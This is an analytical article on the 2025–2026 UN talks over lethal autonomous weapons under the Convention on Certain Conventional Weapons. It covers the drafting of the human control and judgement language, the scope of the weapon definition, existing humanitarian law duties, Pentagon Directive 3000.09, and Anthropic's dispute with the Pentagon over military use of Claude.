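The experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2023 the parties asked the experts to formulate elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be a binding treaty (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then kept a draft that the group revised for about two years.

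"GGE on LAWS" is diplomats' shorthand for this group. In the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the central rule was that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States were to secure it through measures such as these:

- A person assesses the legal obligations, especially the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets.
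- The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can disable or destroy itself.
- The weapon operates inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

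The draft also called on states to provide understandable interfaces, train staff in what the weapon can and can't do, and reduce automation bias as far as possible. These measures would have helped with information and competence. But the draft didn't address how long a person needs to check a target, or how to protect someone who refuses to attack one.

By the final week, the chair was proposing "control and human judgment" instead of "human judgment and control". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the disagreement behind the change. Israel's delegate argued that "human judgment and control", treated as a single concept, invites people to read it as continuous human control over a weapon while it operates. The British delegate wanted "control" to include limits built into the weapon and its surroundings, provided that a person makes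 the legal judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both words. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

Speech-recognition software produces the UN's transcripts, so their exact wording is unreliable. In the transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, held the following week, the chair appears to announce a requirement of "controlling human judgment". But the American delegate described the adopted concepts as "control and human judgment", and the Italian delegate added that people may exercise control directly or indirectly.

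| | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law | States shall refrain, except for training and countermeasures | Removed |
| Weapons that change their own mission parameters | No significant change without a human | Missing, according to France |
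| Modified weapons | A new review after significant changes | No agreement on when and how, according to the United States |

On 3 September, In den Bosch explained why the rule on making and transferring weapons was removed, according to another United Nations transcript. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but still supported the text.

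The limit on weapons changing their own parameters seems to have been removed later. On the afternoon of 4 September, Turkey's delegate was still explaining how Turkey understood it. A week later, France listed it among the missing elements, and Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Removing the limit matters a great deal when people exercise their judgement in advance. A commander who authorises a drone to attack command posts in one district for half an hour has decided very little if the drone can expand the area or extend the time.

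The word "indirectly" could also weaken the requirement. It sensibly allows a commander to control a missile defence by choosing where and when to switch it on. But Bangladesh's delegate warned that it shouldn't let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural", and an officer who approves a list without reading it could claim to exercise some kind of control. Panama regretted that the final report lacked guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Without that guidance, the report gives little help in distinguishing the commander's control from the officer's unread approval.

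Even so, Human Rights Watch judged the adopted text a sufficient foundation for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). By then more than 70 states had supported using the group's work for that purpose, according to Automated Decision Research.

### What the November conference decided

The parties met in Geneva in November for a Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it open treaty negotiations. On 21 November the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts therefore have two more years to work on the instrument, and its legal force is still undecided.

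The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states favoured a binding agreement, but countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it less favourably. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

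The consensus rule, which lets any one country block an agreement, explains much of this. States that want a treaty could negotiate a stronger one elsewhere without that rule, as others did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. But the countries most likely to build these weapons might stay away. For this reason, South Africa warned against moving the talks, even though it wants a negotiating mandate. Those countries might accept a weaker treaty reached by consensus.

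The Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI in general.

### Which systems does the UN text cover?

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari finds that this description leaves key questions open (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

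The word "capable" has the largest effect. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record before the group adopted the report that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it to do. The group had considered proposals to base the description on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them.

There is also an exclusion for cases in which people have already determined the specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch explained that a group means one the planners have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation, not a category of objects from which the weapon chooses. This closely resembles the Pentagon's distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

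Suppose an armed drone can find and attack command posts by itself, but a commander has set it to wait for approval. It finds the officer's building and shows "approve" and "reject" on the screen. The drone can still act alone, so on the chair's reading it remains an autonomous weapon and the requirement of control and human judgement applies.

The chair's emphasis on capability is the better reading of the exclusion, although his explanation does not bind governments. In a debate on the exclusion, one delegation argued that the question should be who determines the target, and that once the people involved have done so, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human" (United Nations transcript). A government could use this argument to claim that the officer determined the specific target by pressing "approve". That makes sense if planners spent a week on the building.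 But if the drone chose the building and the officer had a minute to decide, accepting the argument would let a merely formal approval exempt the weapon from rules meant to prevent such approvals.

A manufacturer could also remove the drone's ability to fire without a signal from an operator. The drone would then probably fall outside the description, even though the officer would still have one minute to look at the same screen. If a software update could restore the ability, lawyers could argue about whether the drone had lost it.

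Software that only nominates targets is further from what the text covers. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, concluded that an earlier draft would not cover AI decision-support systems, although some people argue that they raise similar concerns and fall within the group's mandate. The adopted wording also excludes such software when it passes its list to a person who sends an ordinary missile or a piloted aircraft, because no weapon in that arrangement engages a target without human intervention.

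The result may differ when the software is connected to a weapon that can act alone. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari took to mean that the weapon could not operate without them. On that reading, a military weather station that helps a missile battery would not count as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The newer wording, "operating together", is looser. Sari thinks that in a network where sensors, software and weapons change roles from hour to hour, anything that can help select a target might count as part of an autonomous weapon. In den Bosch thought the new wording meant much the same as the old.

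| Arrangement | Does the description cover it? |
|---|---|
| A drone searches a district and attacks any command post it finds | Yes, because the commander chose only a category |
| The same drone waits for an officer's approval | Probably, because it can still act alone |
| Software nominates a building, and an officer sends an ordinary missile | No |
| The same software passes the building to a drone that can act alone | Unclear |

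The UN text could therefore cover a program one day and not the next, depending on which weapon receives its output, even if the program makes the same errors. In the third arrangement, the officer may understand no more about the building than in the second, and the people inside are in the same danger. Reports about Lavender and Maven mostly concern this arrangement, and the cruise-missile strike on the school in Minab also fits it. The UN text would have added little to the rules for any of these cases.

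States reasonably worry about widening the description of a weapon to include every program that informs a strike. Lawyers would then have to review maps and translation software as weapons, which would waste their time on harmless tools. But a rule could apply to the approval of a strike instead of the machine, for example by requiring the approving officer to see when someone last checked the evidence. The same rule would apply whether Lavender, an autonomous drone or an analyst nominated the target.

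### What still binds the person who approves

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions still bind an officer whom the UN text does not cover, whatever software helped to prepare the attack. The December draft repeated the principle that humanitarian law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

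Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, the attack has to stop.

These rules require more of the officer than the approval screen suggests. If a drone could have checked the building within ten minutes and the strike was not urgent, that check was feasible, and approving the strike without it probably breaks the duty to verify. The commander who allowed only a minute has the same duty, because they also planned the attack. If a missile is seconds from a ship, very little verification is feasible, so the law requires little.

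The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, so it doesn't bind them as a treaty, although the United States and Israel accept the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions as binding. Turkey told the experts that agreeing to the word "must" in the report did not mean it accepted those formulations as settled customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined.

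Enforcement is a larger weakness. For most war crimes, a prosecutor has to prove intent or knowledge, so an officer who carelessly trusts the label "command post" may break the duty to verify without committing a crime. The state may be responsible for the deaths while no individual stands trial. Outsiders also find it hard to show what was feasible, because the military holds the records of who saw what and for how long.

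Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review new weapons before using them. A program that only ranks targets may not need this review because it isn't a weapon. Sari notes that the new UN description could extend the review to some of these programs if they can pass their output to an autonomous weapon, but that it isn't clear whether the drafters intended this.

### Does existing law suffice?

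Russia says that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and sees no convincing case for further restrictions or bans. Its delegate said human control was important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods". Russia expects these weapons to reduce harm in some respects.

In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected that "human judgement and control" was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law. It argued that states understand such terms differently, so making them a single standard would leave more room for conflicting interpretations. It preferred to set out in detail what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons and which measures help people follow them. After the September report, the US delegate praised the new paragraphs on control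 and human judgement as critical advances and asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply.

Turkey joined the consensus conditionally. Its delegate stated that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL [international humanitarian law]". Turkey also said that they do not require constant, direct control, and opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

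States that want a treaty have several replies. Austria fears that a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law. Panama's delegate argued that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon breaks the law. In den Bosch told ThePrint that some in the debate see an accountability gap precisely because the law places obligations on states and people, not machines.

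The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants binding rules, and a few days before the final session it published a working paper on what they should contain (ICRC, 2026). Its delegate said that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The ICRC derives this requirement from existing rules, and it is more modest than opponents of a treaty sometimes imply. It also answers Singapore's objection that nobody could intervene meaningfully during an air defence lasting seconds, because the commander can limit the effects beforehand.

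The ICRC and Turkey agree that human control adds no new legal standard. The practical dispute is over whether the measures that implement it are compulsory. The ICRC holds that every autonomous weapon needs all the basic measures, though the details will vary. Canada did not regard the measures as existing obligations or as a list that must be applied in full. If states may choose among them, a commander could limit where a missile defence system operates but not for how long, and leave it switched on for a month under an air route.

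The ICRC wanted to restore a measure that would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or missile launchers. An office building that an enemy staff has taken over is a military target only because of its use, and it stops being one when the staff leaves. Under this restriction, no autonomous weapon could attack the building in the officer's case on its own, however high the classifier's confidence score. The restriction would not stop a person from approving a strike on the building after only a minute.

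The case for relying on existing law is strongest where the rules were clear and people ignored them. If staff in the Minab case dismissed warnings that their intelligence was old, a new treaty on autonomous weapons would not have stopped them. The case is weaker where the law requires everything "feasible" and leaves the military to decide afterwards what that was. An inspector can check whether a weapon had a time limit much more easily than whether a commander was reasonable. The United States is right that a phrase with several meanings settles little, but its alternative requires a detailed explanation of existing rules, which the group failed to agree on in September. Russia's position would let the state using the weapon decide how much control to keep, so it is hard to see what a requirement for "control" would rule out.

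### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

American policy on autonomous weapons rests on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of an autonomous weapon to the 2012 version. In a working paper on how these weapons select targets, Sari (2026) points out that the revised directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves for the operator.

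The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires testing, training and, for many of them, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. A weapon with an autonomous mode can need that approval even if its crew normally operates it by hand. The UN text treats such weapons in much the same way. Exceptions to the approval requirement include crew-supervised defences against sudden missile attacks.

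The directive has similar limits. It governs weapon systems, so a program that ranks buildings for an officer doesn't need the senior approval. Because it is a department's own policy, a later secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress or another country. It states a general principle of human judgement but gives the officer with one minute no minimum review time and no right to see the original photographs.

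Anthropic, a private company whose Claude models the military was already using, tried to set a firmer limit by refusing to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a public statement that the best current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by moving to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its business with defence contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

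The Pentagon had a serious argument. An elected government, unlike a software supplier, answers to voters and courts for how it fights, and a military can't easily plan an operation around a company's veto. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit when neither a treaty nor the department's own directive prohibits autonomous weapons. Anthropic also had reason to know more than the Pentagon about how its models fail, and it refused on grounds of reliability.

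A contract is still a poor substitute for a law, because it binds one supplier and the Pentagon can buy from another. Anthropic's restriction also covered only full autonomy, as the UN text largely does. It didn't prevent Claude from being used in Maven during the war on Iran, where people formally made the final decisions. Nor did it set conditions for how long those people had to look at a target or what they could check.
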